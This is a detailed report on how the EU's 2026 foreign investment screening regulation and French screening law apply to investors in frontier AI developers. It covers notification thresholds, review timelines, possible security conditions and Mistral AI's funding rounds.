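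Foreign shareholders in European AI developers will therefore not need approval under the new rules for stakes they already hold, however capable the companies' models become. National screening law may have applied when the shareholders invested. The 2019 regulation, including its 15-month period for comments, also continues to apply to foreign direct investments completed by the deadline.

New purchases by existing shareholders may still need approval, because the definition of foreign investment includes investments that maintain lasting links as well as those that create them. For example, a foreign shareholder whose original 15% stake is exempt may need approval to buy new shares in 2029 to keep its stake at that level. The exemption gives investors some reason to complete large deals before the deadline, although they may gain little in countries that already screen AI.

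### Four invented deals

All four deals take place after 17 January 2028, and none of the companies exists.

**A 30% stake in a developer above the threshold.** Suppose a Canadian technology group agrees to buy 30% of a French developer and appoint two of its seven directors. The developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the Commission has not accepted any argument that the model falls outside the systemic-risk category. The shareholding and board seats very probably give the group effective participation, even if it cannot determine the company's policy alone. The group must file the deal and wait for approval before completing it, whether or not the developer has defence customers.

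**The same stake in a smaller civilian developer.** The Canadian group buys 30% of a Danish company, again with two board seats. The company used 10^24 operations to train a language model for customer service. This is above the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model but well below the one for systemic risk. The group has the same influence as before, so whether EU law requires approval depends on the AI clause. If "suitable" for defence has the narrower meaning, it does not. The group must also check whether the company sends its customers' harder questions to an American systemic-risk model, because a product built partly on that model could put the company on the list. Danish law may require approval anyway, and if it does not, the authority may still be able to call the deal in for review.

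If a Norwegian pension fund buys 3% of the French developer, with no board seat, veto or commercial contract, and wants only a financial return, the purchase is a portfolio investment. The regulation does not apply to it, even though the developer trains systemic-risk models. If the buyer were instead the developer's main cloud supplier and got a board seat with its 3%, it might have effective participation, and the deal could need approval.

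If a Japanese group used its long-established Dutch subsidiary to buy all the shares in a Spanish developer with a systemic-risk model, the 2026 regulation would treat the purchase as a foreign investment because the group controls the subsidiary. The subsidiary would have to file in Spain, where the developer is established, and the Spanish authority would make the decision. The 2019 regulation would not have covered the purchase unless the group was using the subsidiary to avoid screening.

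## The 2026 regulation: what authorities weigh and which conditions they can impose

When a deal needs prior authorisation, the host member state's screening authority decides whether the investment is likely to harm security or public order and, if so, what to do about it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a common timetable, common criteria and a list of possible conditions, from limits on voting rights to cybersecurity rules. The list does not include safety testing of AI models, and whether an authority could require it anyway is probably the most important open question about the regulation for frontier AI.

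### One case and its deadlines

Suppose a technology group controlled by a foreign government agrees to buy 25% of a Dutch company and appoint two of its directors. Because the company trains systemic-risk models, the group must file the deal with the Dutch authority and wait for its decision.

The authority has 45 calendar days for its initial review, starting once the filing is complete, so a buyer that is slow to document its ownership delays its own case. During the review, the authority must notify the other member states and the Commission and give them time to respond.

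The table gives the latest day for each step, counted from the complete filing, if messages arrive immediately and the buyer takes 15 days to answer questions. That is the normal limit, but the authority may extend it. The last column is for a private buyer whose case goes to an in-depth investigation and has to be notified.

| Step | State-controlled buyer | Private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Host state notifies the other states and the Commission | Day 15 | Day 45 |
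| Other states say whether they will comment | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| Commission says whether it will issue an opinion | Day 35 | Day 65 |
| Comments due, if the state asked no questions | Day 35 | Day 65 |
| Opinion due, if the Commission asked no questions | Day 45 | Day 75 |
| Buyer's answers arrive, if there were questions | Day 50 | Day 80 |
| Comments due after the answers | Day 65 | Day 95 |
| Opinion due after the answers | Day 75 | Day 105 |

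If nobody signals an interest in the state-controlled group's purchase, the Dutch authority can clear it soon after day 35. But if the Commission asks a question on day 35, its opinion is not due until day 75, and the authority cannot decide before then. National Law Review's *Harmonised, But Not Uniform* (2026) warns that this timing mismatch could force authorities to open in-depth investigations into some deals they would otherwise have cleared.

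An authority could perhaps get around this by deciding within the 45 days that an in-depth investigation is unnecessary, then withholding clearance until the opinion arrives, since the limit applies to that decision. National laws will have to settle whether this is allowed.

EU law sets no deadline for the in-depth investigation. If several member states are screening parts of the same transaction, they must try to align their timing (Debevoise, *Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation Adopted*, 2026). Such transactions made up 19% of notifications in 2024, according to the European Commission. A Dutch developer with subsidiaries in Belgium and Sweden could face three reviews and three sets of conditions, and the authorities would have to discuss whether the conditions were compatible.

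New facts can also lengthen the process. If the developer finished training a much more capable model during the review, the authority would have to tell the other states and the Commission. The authority could then extend their deadlines once, by up to 20 days, if one of them gave good reasons for needing more time.

An authority may decide before the deadlines only if its country's security or public order requires it. The preamble gives the example of preventing the target company's bankruptcy, which could apply to a developer that has run out of money for computing. The buyer's commercial interest in closing quickly is not enough.

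### Which buyers other countries hear about

Under Article 5, the host state must notify every investment in a company on the compulsory list if a foreign government directly or indirectly controls the investor. A government can control an investor through ownership, significant funding, special rights or state-appointed directors and managers, so it need not own most of the shares. The duty exists because, according to the preamble, such an investor is more likely to pursue that government's policy objectives. The same duty applies if the investor is under EU sanctions, or if an authority has refused one of its investments or found significant or repeated breaches of conditions.

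If the buyer were instead a privately owned American cloud company with a clean record, the Dutch authority could clear the deal in its initial review without telling any other country. An in-depth investigation would automatically trigger notification only if the developer took part in an EU programme listed in Annex II or had a subsidiary in another member state. The listed programmes include Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme and the European Defence Fund.

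The host state must also notify a deal if it considers that the deal could harm security or public order in another member state. But a government that welcomes the investment may be slow to recognise that risk.

These filters respond to complaints that the 2019 system circulated too many harmless cases. Under the 2019 regulation, states had to notify every foreign direct investment they formally screened, whoever the investor was. But the filters may also remove some of the cases that matter most for AI. For example, a large American technology company may give a European developer both money and computing power, but it falls outside the automatic rule because it is privately owned.

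As under the 2019 regulation, other governments can comment on a deal they read about in the press, for up to 15 months after completion. If the host state then refuses to screen the deal, it must explain why in writing after any meeting they request. This process is less useful if the host state has already examined and cleared the deal.

### What the Commission's opinion can change

The Commission can issue an opinion if it considers a deal likely to harm more than one member state or an EU programme, or if it has relevant information to add. It may also propose mitigating measures. It could already recommend measures in its opinions under the 2019 regulation, although National Law Review describes this power as new.

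A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* emphasises that the Commission gains no veto. The host state must hold a meeting about the risks if the Commission asks for one, but it then makes the decision itself. Within seven days, it must send an explanation to the Commission and the states that commented, with the operative part of the decision and a summary of the main reasons, including how far it took their views into account.

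The buyer may have completed the purchase by the time this explanation arrives, so the explanation is mostly useful for later cases. A government that has to justify itself to the same colleagues every few months may become more careful. A&O Shearman expects the duty to increase accountability and perhaps make national decisions more consistent with each other.

The 2026 regulation weakens the Commission's formal position in one respect. Host states had to take "utmost account" of a Commission opinion about an EU programme under the 2019 regulation, but now they need only give it due consideration, even if the developer takes part in a large EU research project.

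The host state cannot dismiss a warning just because its own security is not at risk. Suppose Belgium warns that its hospitals depend on the Dutch developer's models. The Dutch authority must consider this, and Dutch law must give it the means to do so. The authority could then require the developer to keep supplying the Belgian hospitals, but the regulation would not oblige it to accept Belgium's assessment.

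Article 8 also allows the Commission to send all member states an opinion about two or more investments that could be harmful together. For example, if a foreign cloud company acquired board seats at developers in four countries, each host state might see only a modest minority stake, while the Commission could describe the combined influence. The four governments would still decide separately.

The Commission may use information from notified cases when it oversees the application of EU law. It could therefore take a host state to the Court of Justice if that state ignored its procedural duties or imposed conditions that breach the Treaty. A host state that properly considered the Commission's opinion but still disagreed would not have broken the regulation.

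### What counts as a risk

Article 19 requires authorities to consider the investor and the investment's possible effects, such as those on the availability of critical technologies, "including outside the Union as a result of the foreign investment". That wording covers both the risk that a buyer takes a technology abroad and the risk that Europe loses access to it.

Authorities must also consider the protection of intellectual property and other intangible assets. The preamble's examples are trade secrets, databases, algorithms and processes. For an AI developer, such assets would include model weights, training code, datasets and unpublished research. Another factor is whether the investor could access or control sensitive information, such as users' conversations with a chatbot or documents a ministry uploads to it.

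Authorities weigh an investment's effect on the supply of critical inputs, which explicitly include services. If a hospital or a power company relied on a developer's model, the authority could consider what would happen if the new owner withdrew it. Authorities also weigh effects on elections and the media, which could matter if many people got their news through the developer's products.

Annex III, the list of technologies that authorities must consider in particular, includes AI only as "AI-enabled systems", under robotics and autonomous systems. General-purpose models are in Annex I, which determines when approval is compulsory. An authority can still treat such models as critical technologies because Annex III is not exhaustive, and it would be odd to require approval for a deal because of a technology and then ignore that technology in the assessment.

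Authorities are likely to decide many AI cases on the facts about the investor. They must consider whether the investor is likely to serve a foreign government's political aims, for example by using its stake to pressure the EU or a member state. A state-owned buyer might threaten to withdraw a model from public services unless the EU dropped a trade measure.

Authorities must also consider whether the investor is likely to help develop another country's military capabilities. Read literally, this criterion could apply to a private American company that supplies the US armed forces, because it is not limited to state-owned companies or to Europe's rivals. An authority can reasonably give less weight to military links with an ally, but it should base that decision on the facts of the case, because Article 4 prohibits screening rules that discriminate between non-EU countries.

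Authorities also weigh whether the investor's home country can oblige it to share information for intelligence purposes "without due process or oversight mechanisms". The regulation names no countries. Many states have laws that compel companies to assist their intelligence services, so disputes will probably be about how well courts and other bodies supervise those services.

Other warning signs include breaches of earlier conditions, evasion of sanctions, support for internal repression and opaque ownership. Under the preamble, authorities should also look for informal influence, such as threats or political pressure on the investor's directors. This matters if a company looks independent on paper but its founders have families and property in a country whose government can pressure them.

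National authorities may consider additional factors. The Commission will provide an optional form for assessing risks and may carry out its own assessments of particular technologies, investors or European companies. It will share these assessments with all national authorities through a secure database. A detailed assessment of foreign influence over AI developers could help smaller countries whose authorities have little technical expertise.

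### Conditions for a model developer

If the authority concludes that a deal is likely to harm security or public order, it must impose measures that resolve the problem, prohibit the deal, or, if the deal has already closed, order it undone. Article 20 gives eight examples of mitigating measures.

**Governance.** The authority could refuse the foreign group its two seats on the Dutch developer's board, or let it appoint directors but exclude them from discussions about defence customers. It could also require an independent director responsible for security.

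A condition on voting rights might let an investor own 25% of the shares but have only 10% of the votes, or require it to give up a veto over the annual budget. Such limits are easy to write and check, but they do much less to restrain an investor that supplies most of the developer's computing power and can apply pressure through that contract.

**Limits on access to technology and information** are probably the most important measure for a model developer. The authority could prohibit the buyer's staff from accessing model weights, training code and unreleased models, and require the developer to log every access by its own employees. If the developer stored its models on the buyer's servers, it might also need strong encryption or a different host. These limits could not protect weights that the developer had already published.

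Authorities could require the developer to supply a particular customer. For example, the developer might have to serve the Dutch armed forces for ten years, or give them a copy of the model to run on their own computers. The copy would offer better protection, because a foreign owner is most likely to break a promise of continued service during the kind of crisis the promise was meant to cover.

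**Continuation of the business.** The authority could stop the buyer from closing the laboratory or moving its research team abroad. It would need a security reason, such as keeping expertise that the armed forces depend on, and saving local jobs would not be enough.

Authorities can require developers to obtain critical components from **secure and reliable suppliers**. This clearly covers chips, but it is less clear that cloud computing is a "component". An authority might still try to use this condition to require a second cloud provider, so that the buyer could not shut down the developer's work. The list of conditions is not exhaustive, so the authority could also impose that requirement separately.

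Cybersecurity protocols could require the developer to keep its training systems off the buyer's network, restrict the export of large files and hire outside testers to try to steal the model weights. They could also protect against rogue employees and foreign hackers, as long as the authority could explain how the investment increased those risks.

The authority could require the developer to store and process its customers' conversations and documents in the EU. If the parent company's staff could still read this data remotely, a foreign government could order the company to hand it over, so the authority would also need to limit access.

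In March 2026 the Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, which would attach economic conditions such as job creation, technology transfer and majority EU ownership to some foreign investments above €100 million. According to A&O Shearman, the proposal covers electric vehicles, batteries, solar technology and critical raw materials, but not AI. A screening authority that wanted a foreign buyer to fund more AI research in Europe would still have to show that this addressed a security risk.

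### Could an authority require safety tests or delay a release?

The Dutch authority might want the developer to test every new model for its ability to help users carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and to postpone a release if the results are bad. Article 20 neither expressly allows nor prohibits such conditions.

One argument for allowing safety conditions is the regulation's wording. It says mitigating measures "may include" eight examples, which National Law Review calls an illustrative list, and defines a mitigating measure as "any condition" that serves the required purpose. Some safety tests would also fit the examples. Checking whether an attacker can steal a model's weights or take control of the model with malicious instructions is ordinary cybersecurity work. The authority could also use a governance condition to create a safety committee, or require the developer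 to continue its existing testing.

The case would be strongest if the buyer planned to make the developer less careful. Suppose the buyer's business plan was to dismiss half the testing staff and bring the next release forward by three months, and earlier tests had found that the developer's models could help attackers disable a power grid. The investment would then increase the danger to essential services, whose protection is a public security interest under the preamble. Requiring the developer to keep its existing tests would be a fairly direct response.

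The main argument against safety conditions is that, under the rest of the definition, a mitigating measure must resolve a negative effect "arising from a foreign investment". As with a prohibition, the authority cannot rely on a danger the model posed before the deal. It has to identify something the buyer would change, such as the testing budget, the people with access or the customers.

The authority must also consider whether other EU or national measures are available and appropriate. The AI Act is the obvious one, and a developer could cite it to argue that the screening authority should leave model testing to the Commission. The authority might answer that the Commission could not act in time or was not looking at the risk from this particular buyer.

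Under Article 20(3), only prohibiting a deal or ordering it undone is a last resort, although Debevoise describes conditions as one too. A condition must be proportionate, and the authority must consider the alternatives, but it does not have to prove that every other law would fail. The AI Act therefore weakens the case for a safety condition but does not rule one out.

A comparison with domestic companies also counts against broad safety conditions. Suppose a second Dutch developer has an identical model and only EU shareholders, none of them under foreign control. The regulation would not cover an investment by those shareholders, so the company could release its model without the extra tests. If the Dutch government considered the model a serious threat only when a foreigner bought shares, a court would ask why, and the government would need a reason that concerned the foreign buyer rather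 than the model.

Delaying a release is harder to justify than requiring a test, because it directly restricts the company's business. The authority could probably prevent the developer from giving a new model to the foreign group until adequate access controls were in place. It might also delay a public release for a few weeks if the buyer had rushed the security work. But a rule that the developer could not release anything until the authority judged it safe would turn approval of a share purchase into a licence for the company's products. The definition of a mitigating measure gives little support for such a rule.

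The better reading is that authorities can require safety evaluations that address a danger the buyer adds, but cannot use a deal to impose a general safety regime on the developer. No court has tested this reading yet.

In practice, conditions could go further than the regulation clearly allows, because the buyer and the developer may accept a questionable testing requirement to close the deal rather than challenge it in court. A developer that already runs most of the tests would have even less reason to object.

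Timing would limit even a lawful condition. The authority can impose one only when there is an investment to screen, and the developer may train a far more capable model two years later. The regulation gives the authority no general power to add conditions then. A careful authority would write the original condition to cover future models, but it would have to explain in advance how the buyer would make those models more dangerous.

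### Monitoring and penalties

National authorities must monitor compliance with their decisions, act against attempts to get around them and have sufficient resources for this work. The regulation sets no minimum number of inspections or staff. Authorities can check a voting cap with little more than the minutes of shareholder meetings, but to check that nobody has copied a model's weights they need access logs, people who can interpret them and some assurance that the developer has not altered them.

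An authority could write these checks into the approval, for example by requiring an outside auditor to inspect the systems every six months. Employees might also alert it to breaches. Authorities must publish contact details that companies, trade unions, civil society groups and others can use to send them information about foreign investments in confidence. A researcher who noticed the buyer's engineers using a restricted system could report it this way.

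Member states must be able to impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties on foreign investors that breach conditions or fail to file a deal. EU law sets no amounts, so the same breach could cost much more in one country than in another. The requirement covers only investors, so if the developer's managers skipped a compulsory test without the investor's involvement, the authority might need additional powers under national law to punish the developer.

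States must also have the power to deal with the consequences of a breach within their territory. That could mean cutting off the buyer's access or restoring a supply contract, but the regulation does not specify whether the authority can order a sale of the shares after a breach. If the Dutch developer's training computers were in Sweden, the two countries would have to try to cooperate on inspections and enforcement, each under its own law.

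If an investor has significantly or repeatedly broken conditions in one member state, any other state must notify the investor's later investments in companies on the compulsory list and consider the breach when assessing them. For a technology group that hopes to invest across Europe, this may be a stronger deterrent than a fine. But states can choose whether to record such breaches in the shared database. If the Dutch authority did not record one, the next country might have to rely on what the investor disclosed.

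## France and the foreign shareholders of Mistral AI

Mistral AI was the only European company among the five developers that Reuters named in 2025, and because it is French, France screens foreign investment in it. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led Mistral's largest funding round so far, in September 2026. French screening law covers AI research, but for unlisted companies such as Mistral it generally applies only when a non-European investor reaches 25% of the voting rights or gains control. Such an investor can therefore buy a large minority stake in Mistral without asking the government.

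### When an investor needs the minister's approval

Some foreign investments in France need the economy minister's prior authorisation. According to official testimony to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the investor must file with the ministry's Treasury department when a deal meets three criteria: the investor is foreign, the French company carries out a sensitive activity, and the law covers that type of deal. The Treasury's *Foreign Investment Screening in France* (2024) sets out the types covered.

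| Type of deal | Investor from the EU or EEA | Investor from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring control of a French company | Covered | Covered |
| Buying all or part of a business line | Covered | Covered |
| Crossing 25% of the voting rights | Not covered | Covered |
| Crossing 10% of the voting rights in a listed company | Not covered | Covered, with a faster procedure |

The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The rules set no minimum deal value, so they can apply even to a small start-up.

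France introduced the 10% trigger in July 2020 as a temporary measure against opportunistic purchases during the pandemic and made it permanent in January 2024. The minister has ten business days to decide whether a purchase that crosses the 10% threshold needs a full review. A decree of 2 August 2026 lowered the threshold from 25% to 10% for French companies listed outside the EU (Joubioux, 2026, *France tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms*). Its stated aim was to prevent opportunistic purchases that could threaten national security (quoted in Patton, *France tightens oversight of foreign investment to protect national security*). The decree left the threshold at 25% for unlisted companies such as Mistral.

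The 10% trigger would start to matter if Mistral went public. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was not for sale and planned to list its shares. Before the decree, a listing in New York would have let a non-European investor build up almost 25% of the votes without approval. Now the investor would have to notify the Treasury at 10%. Even if approved at that level, the investor would need a separate filing to go past 25% later, under guidelines that France published in July 2025, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

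### Whether French law covers Mistral's work

Dechert names AI among the critical technologies on the French list, alongside semiconductors, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Mondaq's *FDI screening and equity financings of French growth companies*, a March 2023 guide by the law firm Jeantet, says AI research is covered only if it concerns AI "used in activities considered sensitive or essential", such as defence, energy supply or public health. Neither the law nor the ministry's guidelines at the time defined AI, and officials judged each case separately. The head of the screening office said this case-by-case review was especially important for AI, because the rules apply to early-stage research and on the basis of possible future uses.

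Mistral very probably falls within this definition. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the ministry's services access to the company's models. Mistral also lists Airbus, which makes military aircraft, as a customer.

French law currently covers research and development in AI but not production, according to McDermott's *Foreign investment in France*. The exclusion makes no difference to Mistral, which develops its own models. McDermott expects the 2026 regulation to add production, but the final version of its AI clause leaves production out.

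The minister has 30 business days to clear a deal, find that it needs no approval or open a second phase of up to 45 more business days. If the minister has not replied by the end of the second phase, the deal is refused. In 2024, conditional approvals took about 11 weeks on average, 19 business days less than the 75-business-day limit, according to the French Treasury's *Foreign Investment Screening in France* (2025). An interministerial committee advises on how sensitive the company's work is.

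### How often France attaches conditions

In 2025 the Treasury received 418 filings, up from 392 the year before. Gide reports that 384 of them were requests for authorisation, 30 asked whether an activity fell under the rules and four used the fast procedure for listed companies. The ministry decided 323 requests for authorisation. It found that 167 of the deals (52%) fell under the rules, and it attached conditions to 49% of those, or about 82.

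Across the EU, only 9% of screened cases were cleared with conditions. Part of the difference arises because the French percentage excludes deals that turned out not to need approval. With those deals included, about 25% of the 323 French decisions imposed conditions, still well above the EU figure. The comparison is rough because each country defines formal screening differently.

France seems somewhat stricter about research on critical technologies. Skadden's *French Authorities Release 2025 Annual Report and Update Guidelines on FDI Rules* (2025) reports that 61% of approvals in this group were conditional in 2024, compared with 54% of all approvals. But the group made up only 14% of approvals that year, or about 25 deals, which could have involved anything from biotechnology to photonics. In 2025 its share fell to 11%, or about 18 deals. The Treasury might not count an investment in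 Mistral in this group, because it has a separate "mixed" category for companies whose work spans more than one type of sensitive activity.

France rarely refuses foreign investments. It refused six between 2022 and 2024 because no conditions could have protected its national interests. Dechert gives the example of Flowserve, an American group that tried to buy two makers of valves for French nuclear submarines and reactors. Other investors withdrew because they expected a refusal or could not accept the minister's terms.

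### Security committees, golden shares and proxy boards

The French Treasury's 2025 report groups the usual conditions by purpose. Some keep a sensitive activity in France and out of reach of foreign laws that could interfere with it. Others protect know-how, for example by requiring a French company to keep holding a set of medical patents. The ministry can also change how a company is governed, for instance by requiring a security committee that submits strategic decisions to a government representative for approval. Investors may have to send annual reports and admit inspectors.

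All of these conditions could be adapted to an AI developer. A security committee at Mistral could review any transfer of unreleased model weights to a foreign shareholder, and inspectors could examine the access logs. Enforcement may be less strict than the conditions themselves, since McDermott reports that the screening office finds investors' annual compliance reports inadequate and is considering a standard format.

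In early 2026 France went further and used several approvals to put the state or French investors inside the company. Lê Horovitz and Ghedira (2026), in *M&A and Foreign Investment Control*, describe three such deals:

- Loar, an American group, bought LMB Aerospace, which makes cooling equipment for military programmes. The French state received a golden share that lets it block certain strategic decisions, as well as a presence in the company's governing bodies. Loar also had to keep LMB's activities in France.
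- Mara, another American group, bought 64% of Exaion, a subsidiary of the power company EDF that provides high-performance computing and secure cloud services. The French billionaire Xavier Niel's investment company took a stake in Mara's French arm, and French investors got most of the board seats.
- BC Partners, a British fund, bought the medicine maker Biogaran. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, took 15% and a board seat.

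Exaion is the closest of these cases to AI, because its buyer could have gained control over computing infrastructure and hosted data. The government told the Assemblée nationale that it had imposed extremely strict conditions on LMB and Exaion. Similar terms would be fairly easy to arrange at Mistral, where Bpifrance is already a shareholder.

In January 2026, the economy minister blocked Eutelsat, a French satellite operator, from selling a majority stake in its ground antennas to a fund run by the Swedish investment firm EQT. The state was Eutelsat's largest shareholder and the French army was a customer. According to Lê Horovitz and Ghedira, the government based its refusal on the importance of the antennas, not on the buyer's identity or nationality. The same reasoning could be used to stop a European buyer from taking control of a French AI developer. It might be hard to defend in court,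 though, because in the Xella case the Court of Justice asked whether the acquisition itself created a serious threat.

A bill tabled in the Assemblée nationale on 3 March 2026 would make such governance conditions close to automatic. A French company whose foreign investor received authorisation would have to set up a "proxy board" of only French nationals, even if the minister had attached no other conditions. The board could veto decisions on governance, reorganisation and the transfer of know-how that were likely to affect France's essential interests, and a state representative would attend as an observer. The minister could exempt a company by giving specific reasons.

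At an AI developer, a proxy board could stop a foreign owner from moving the research team abroad or copying unreleased models. The board would have to understand the company well enough to judge which transfers mattered, and it could slow ordinary decisions about research and computing. The nationality rule looks vulnerable under EU law because it would exclude a Dutch or German security expert as well as an American one.

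### Who has funded Mistral

Mistral was founded in 2023 and has raised its money from a mixture of American, European and Asian investors.

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (United States) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, including debt | General Catalyst (United States) |
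| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

Microsoft also put in €15 million in February 2024 as part of a wider partnership.

ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced semiconductors, invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 and received about 11% of the company. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, including the new money. ASML's chief financial officer also joined Mistral's strategic committee in an advisory role.

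A year later, Mistral's valuation nearly doubled to more than €21 billion, including the €3 billion raised in a new funding round. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) reported the round on 8 September, and Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes it as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung's co-leads were the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped to set up and EQT manages, and PSG Equity, an American investment firm that already held shares in Mistral.

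Advent, BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg invested for the first time. Existing shareholders that invested again include a16z, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Salesforce Ventures from the United States, and ASML, Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and Eurazeo from Europe. *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (Boero, 2026) asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital. The investors' names alone don't show this, because Mistral did not announce how much each investor bought or what rights came with the shares.

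### Could anyone have reached 25%?

The published figures put an upper limit on the stake a newcomer could have bought. The round raised €3 billion and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion afterwards, so the new money bought less than 14.3% of the company (3 ÷ 21). At least 20 investors divided that stake, so Samsung's share must have been smaller still. Buying 25% at that price would have taken more than €5.25 billion.

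An existing shareholder could have come closer to 25% by adding new shares to its old ones. But the round diluted existing stakes, reducing a 10% stake to about 8.6%. Even a shareholder that bought the entire round would have needed 12.5% beforehand to reach 25%. ASML, which is not subject to the 25% rule because it is Dutch, would have fallen from 11% to about 9.4% if it had bought nothing, and would have needed to invest about €330 million to stay at 11%.

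These proportions were not unusual. Jeantet cites a survey of leading French start-ups in which the third and fourth major funding rounds diluted existing shareholders by 13% to 14% on average. Foreign investors can therefore supply most of a developer's funding over several years without any one of them crossing 25%.

### Votes, board seats and vetoes

The arithmetic above concerns capital, but France's approval requirement is based on voting rights. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form that can give different shares different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a foreign investor buys 15. If the founders hold 40 shares with two votes each and every other share has one, the investor has 15 of 140 votes, or 10.7%. If instead 45 of the other investors' shares carry no votes and every remaining share has one, the investor has 15 of 55 votes,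 or 27%, and needs approval.

Published percentages can also include shares that do not exist yet. ASML's 11% is "fully diluted", which means the total includes shares that employees and others could later acquire through options. Until they do, ASML holds somewhat more than 11% of the existing capital.

Foreign investors can also cross the threshold together, because French law adds up the votes of those that act in concert. Investors act in concert when they have agreed on how to buy, sell or vote their shares to pursue a common policy or gain control. Mistral's non-European shareholders may well hold more than 25% between them, but that alone does not mean they are acting in concert. The ministry would look for evidence in their agreements. According to Jeantet, this could include long commitments not to sell, limits on each party's holding and mutual rights to approve share transfers.

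Such terms are common in start-up funding, which leaves investors unsure whether they are acting in concert. They can ask the ministry in advance whether a company's activity is sensitive, but they cannot ask it to settle this question.

A board seat gives an investor no extra votes at shareholder meetings, but it can matter for the other main trigger, control, which also applies to European investors. The ministry's guidelines allow officials to treat certain minority rights as evidence that several shareholders control a company jointly. ASML's advisory seat is weak evidence of joint control. A right to veto Mistral's budget, its choice of chief executive or its large computing contracts would be much stronger evidence, and an investor with such rights might need approval even with an 11% stake.

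Mistral's announcement of the 2026 round does not mention voting rights, board seats or screening. The Treasury's annual figures are totals, so they do not show whether it has ever examined a stake in Mistral. Judging by the size of the round alone, no new investor needed approval unless it obtained unusually strong voting or governance rights or acted in concert with others.

### A future deal under the 2026 regulation

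From 17 January 2028, France will have to require prior authorisation for foreign investments in companies on the EU's compulsory list. Mistral will probably be on it for two separate reasons.

The first is the systemic-risk entry, because Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 is above the compute threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold, as France has urged, Mistral could drop out of this entry unless it has trained a larger model by then. The higher threshold would then reduce Mistral's duties under the AI Act and, as a side effect, remove one of the grounds on which EU law requires France to screen Mistral's investors.

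The second reason is defence. A model that the armed forces use under an agreement with their ministry should qualify even if "suitable" for defence is read narrowly. Mistral has also partnered with Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, since February 2025. This reason looks more secure than systemic risk because it does not depend on a compute estimate or on a figure that the Commission can change.

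The larger change may be in how much influence an investor can gain without approval. Suppose a non-European technology group with 8% of Mistral buys another 6% in 2029, and receives a board seat and a veto over the annual budget. Its 14% stake would be below the French threshold of 25%. Under the 2026 regulation, the group would probably have effective participation in Mistral's management, so the purchase would need approval unless France is allowed to keep its threshold. Baker McKenzie reads the regulation as allowing this. If that reading is wrong, France will have to lower the threshold or add a test based on influence.

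The new rules will not let France reopen the deals in which ASML, Samsung and the others bought their stakes in 2025 and 2026, because those deals closed before the rules apply. The shareholders with the most influence over Mistral may therefore already hold their stakes by 2028.

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the minister would mostly worry about unreleased models, customers' data, the research team and continued service to the armed forces. Conditions on LMB and Exaion already address similar risks, such as losing a defence supplier or control over sensitive hosted data.

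### Tighter screening or more money?

French politicians have been pressing for stricter rules. *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (Jolivet and de Lépinau, 2025) evaluated the regime for the Assemblée nationale. According to Dechert, it made 22 recommendations, including a longer list of sectors and a power to intervene after a deal has closed. The 2026 regulation requires France to have a power of that kind by January 2028 anyway. A second bill from March 2026, published by the Assemblée nationale, criticises the current definition of strategic sectors as too narrow or fragmented.

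The government has moved in the same direction, publishing its economic security doctrine for the first time on 24 September 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Bercy resserre les garde-fous autour des technologies stratégiques* reports that the doctrine lists AI among the technologies that France must keep under its control, and that it puts more emphasis on start-ups that could become strategic. This is a sensible concern in AI, where a company can go from its first funding round to a contract with the armed forces in under three years. A foreign investor that arrives early may have considerable influence by the time anyone considers the company sensitive.

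The argument against stricter screening is that French AI companies cannot raise enough money at home. Jeantet cites a figure from the industry group France Digitale that nearly half the investors in 120 leading French start-ups in 2021 were from outside Europe. Start-ups typically need new funding every 12 to 20 months and are often losing money when they raise it. A review can last up to 75 business days (about 15 weeks), which is a large part of that time. If its funding is delayed, a developer may also have to wait for the computers it needs while its American competitors continue training their models.

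Jean-Louis Thiériot accepts much of this argument. He is one of three members of parliament whose report called for a radical change in France's approach to economic security. After the August 2026 decree, he wrote in a post that Joubioux quotes, "Protecting our companies is not enough. We must also give them the means to ..." Boursorama's *Concilier sécurité économique et investissements étrangers, l'exercice d'équilibriste de Bercy* (2026) describes the economy ministry as trying to tighten its checks without driving investors away.

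A parliamentary summary published by the Assemblée nationale calls strategic sectors "particularly vulnerable" because they need finance. This is an argument both for and against screening foreign investment. A developer running out of money may have to accept a hostile buyer's terms, but it also has the most to lose if the government blocks the deal.

The veto of Eutelsat's sale cost the company about €550 million. Within weeks, Eutelsat announced a state-backed loan of around €1 billion for new satellites. The loan was not simply compensation for the lost sale, but the state was clearly able to help. If France had blocked Mistral's 2026 round, someone would have had to find €3 billion, and then do the same for the next round.

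Some evidence suggests that screening does not deter investors. According to Gide, France was Europe's top destination for foreign direct investment for the seventh year running in 2025, while attaching conditions to about half of the sensitive deals it approved. But that ranking covers every kind of investment, including factories and warehouses, so it is weak evidence of whether a technology fund would accept a proxy board at an AI developer.

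Mistral's funding history suggests that European money is available, but from few sources. ASML alone supplied about three quarters of the September 2025 round. If European companies and public funds could supply that much every year, France could be much more selective about other investors. The September 2026 round suggests that they cannot yet. The Scaleup Europe Fund, Bpifrance and Luxembourg supported it, but it still had a South Korean lead investor and several American participants.

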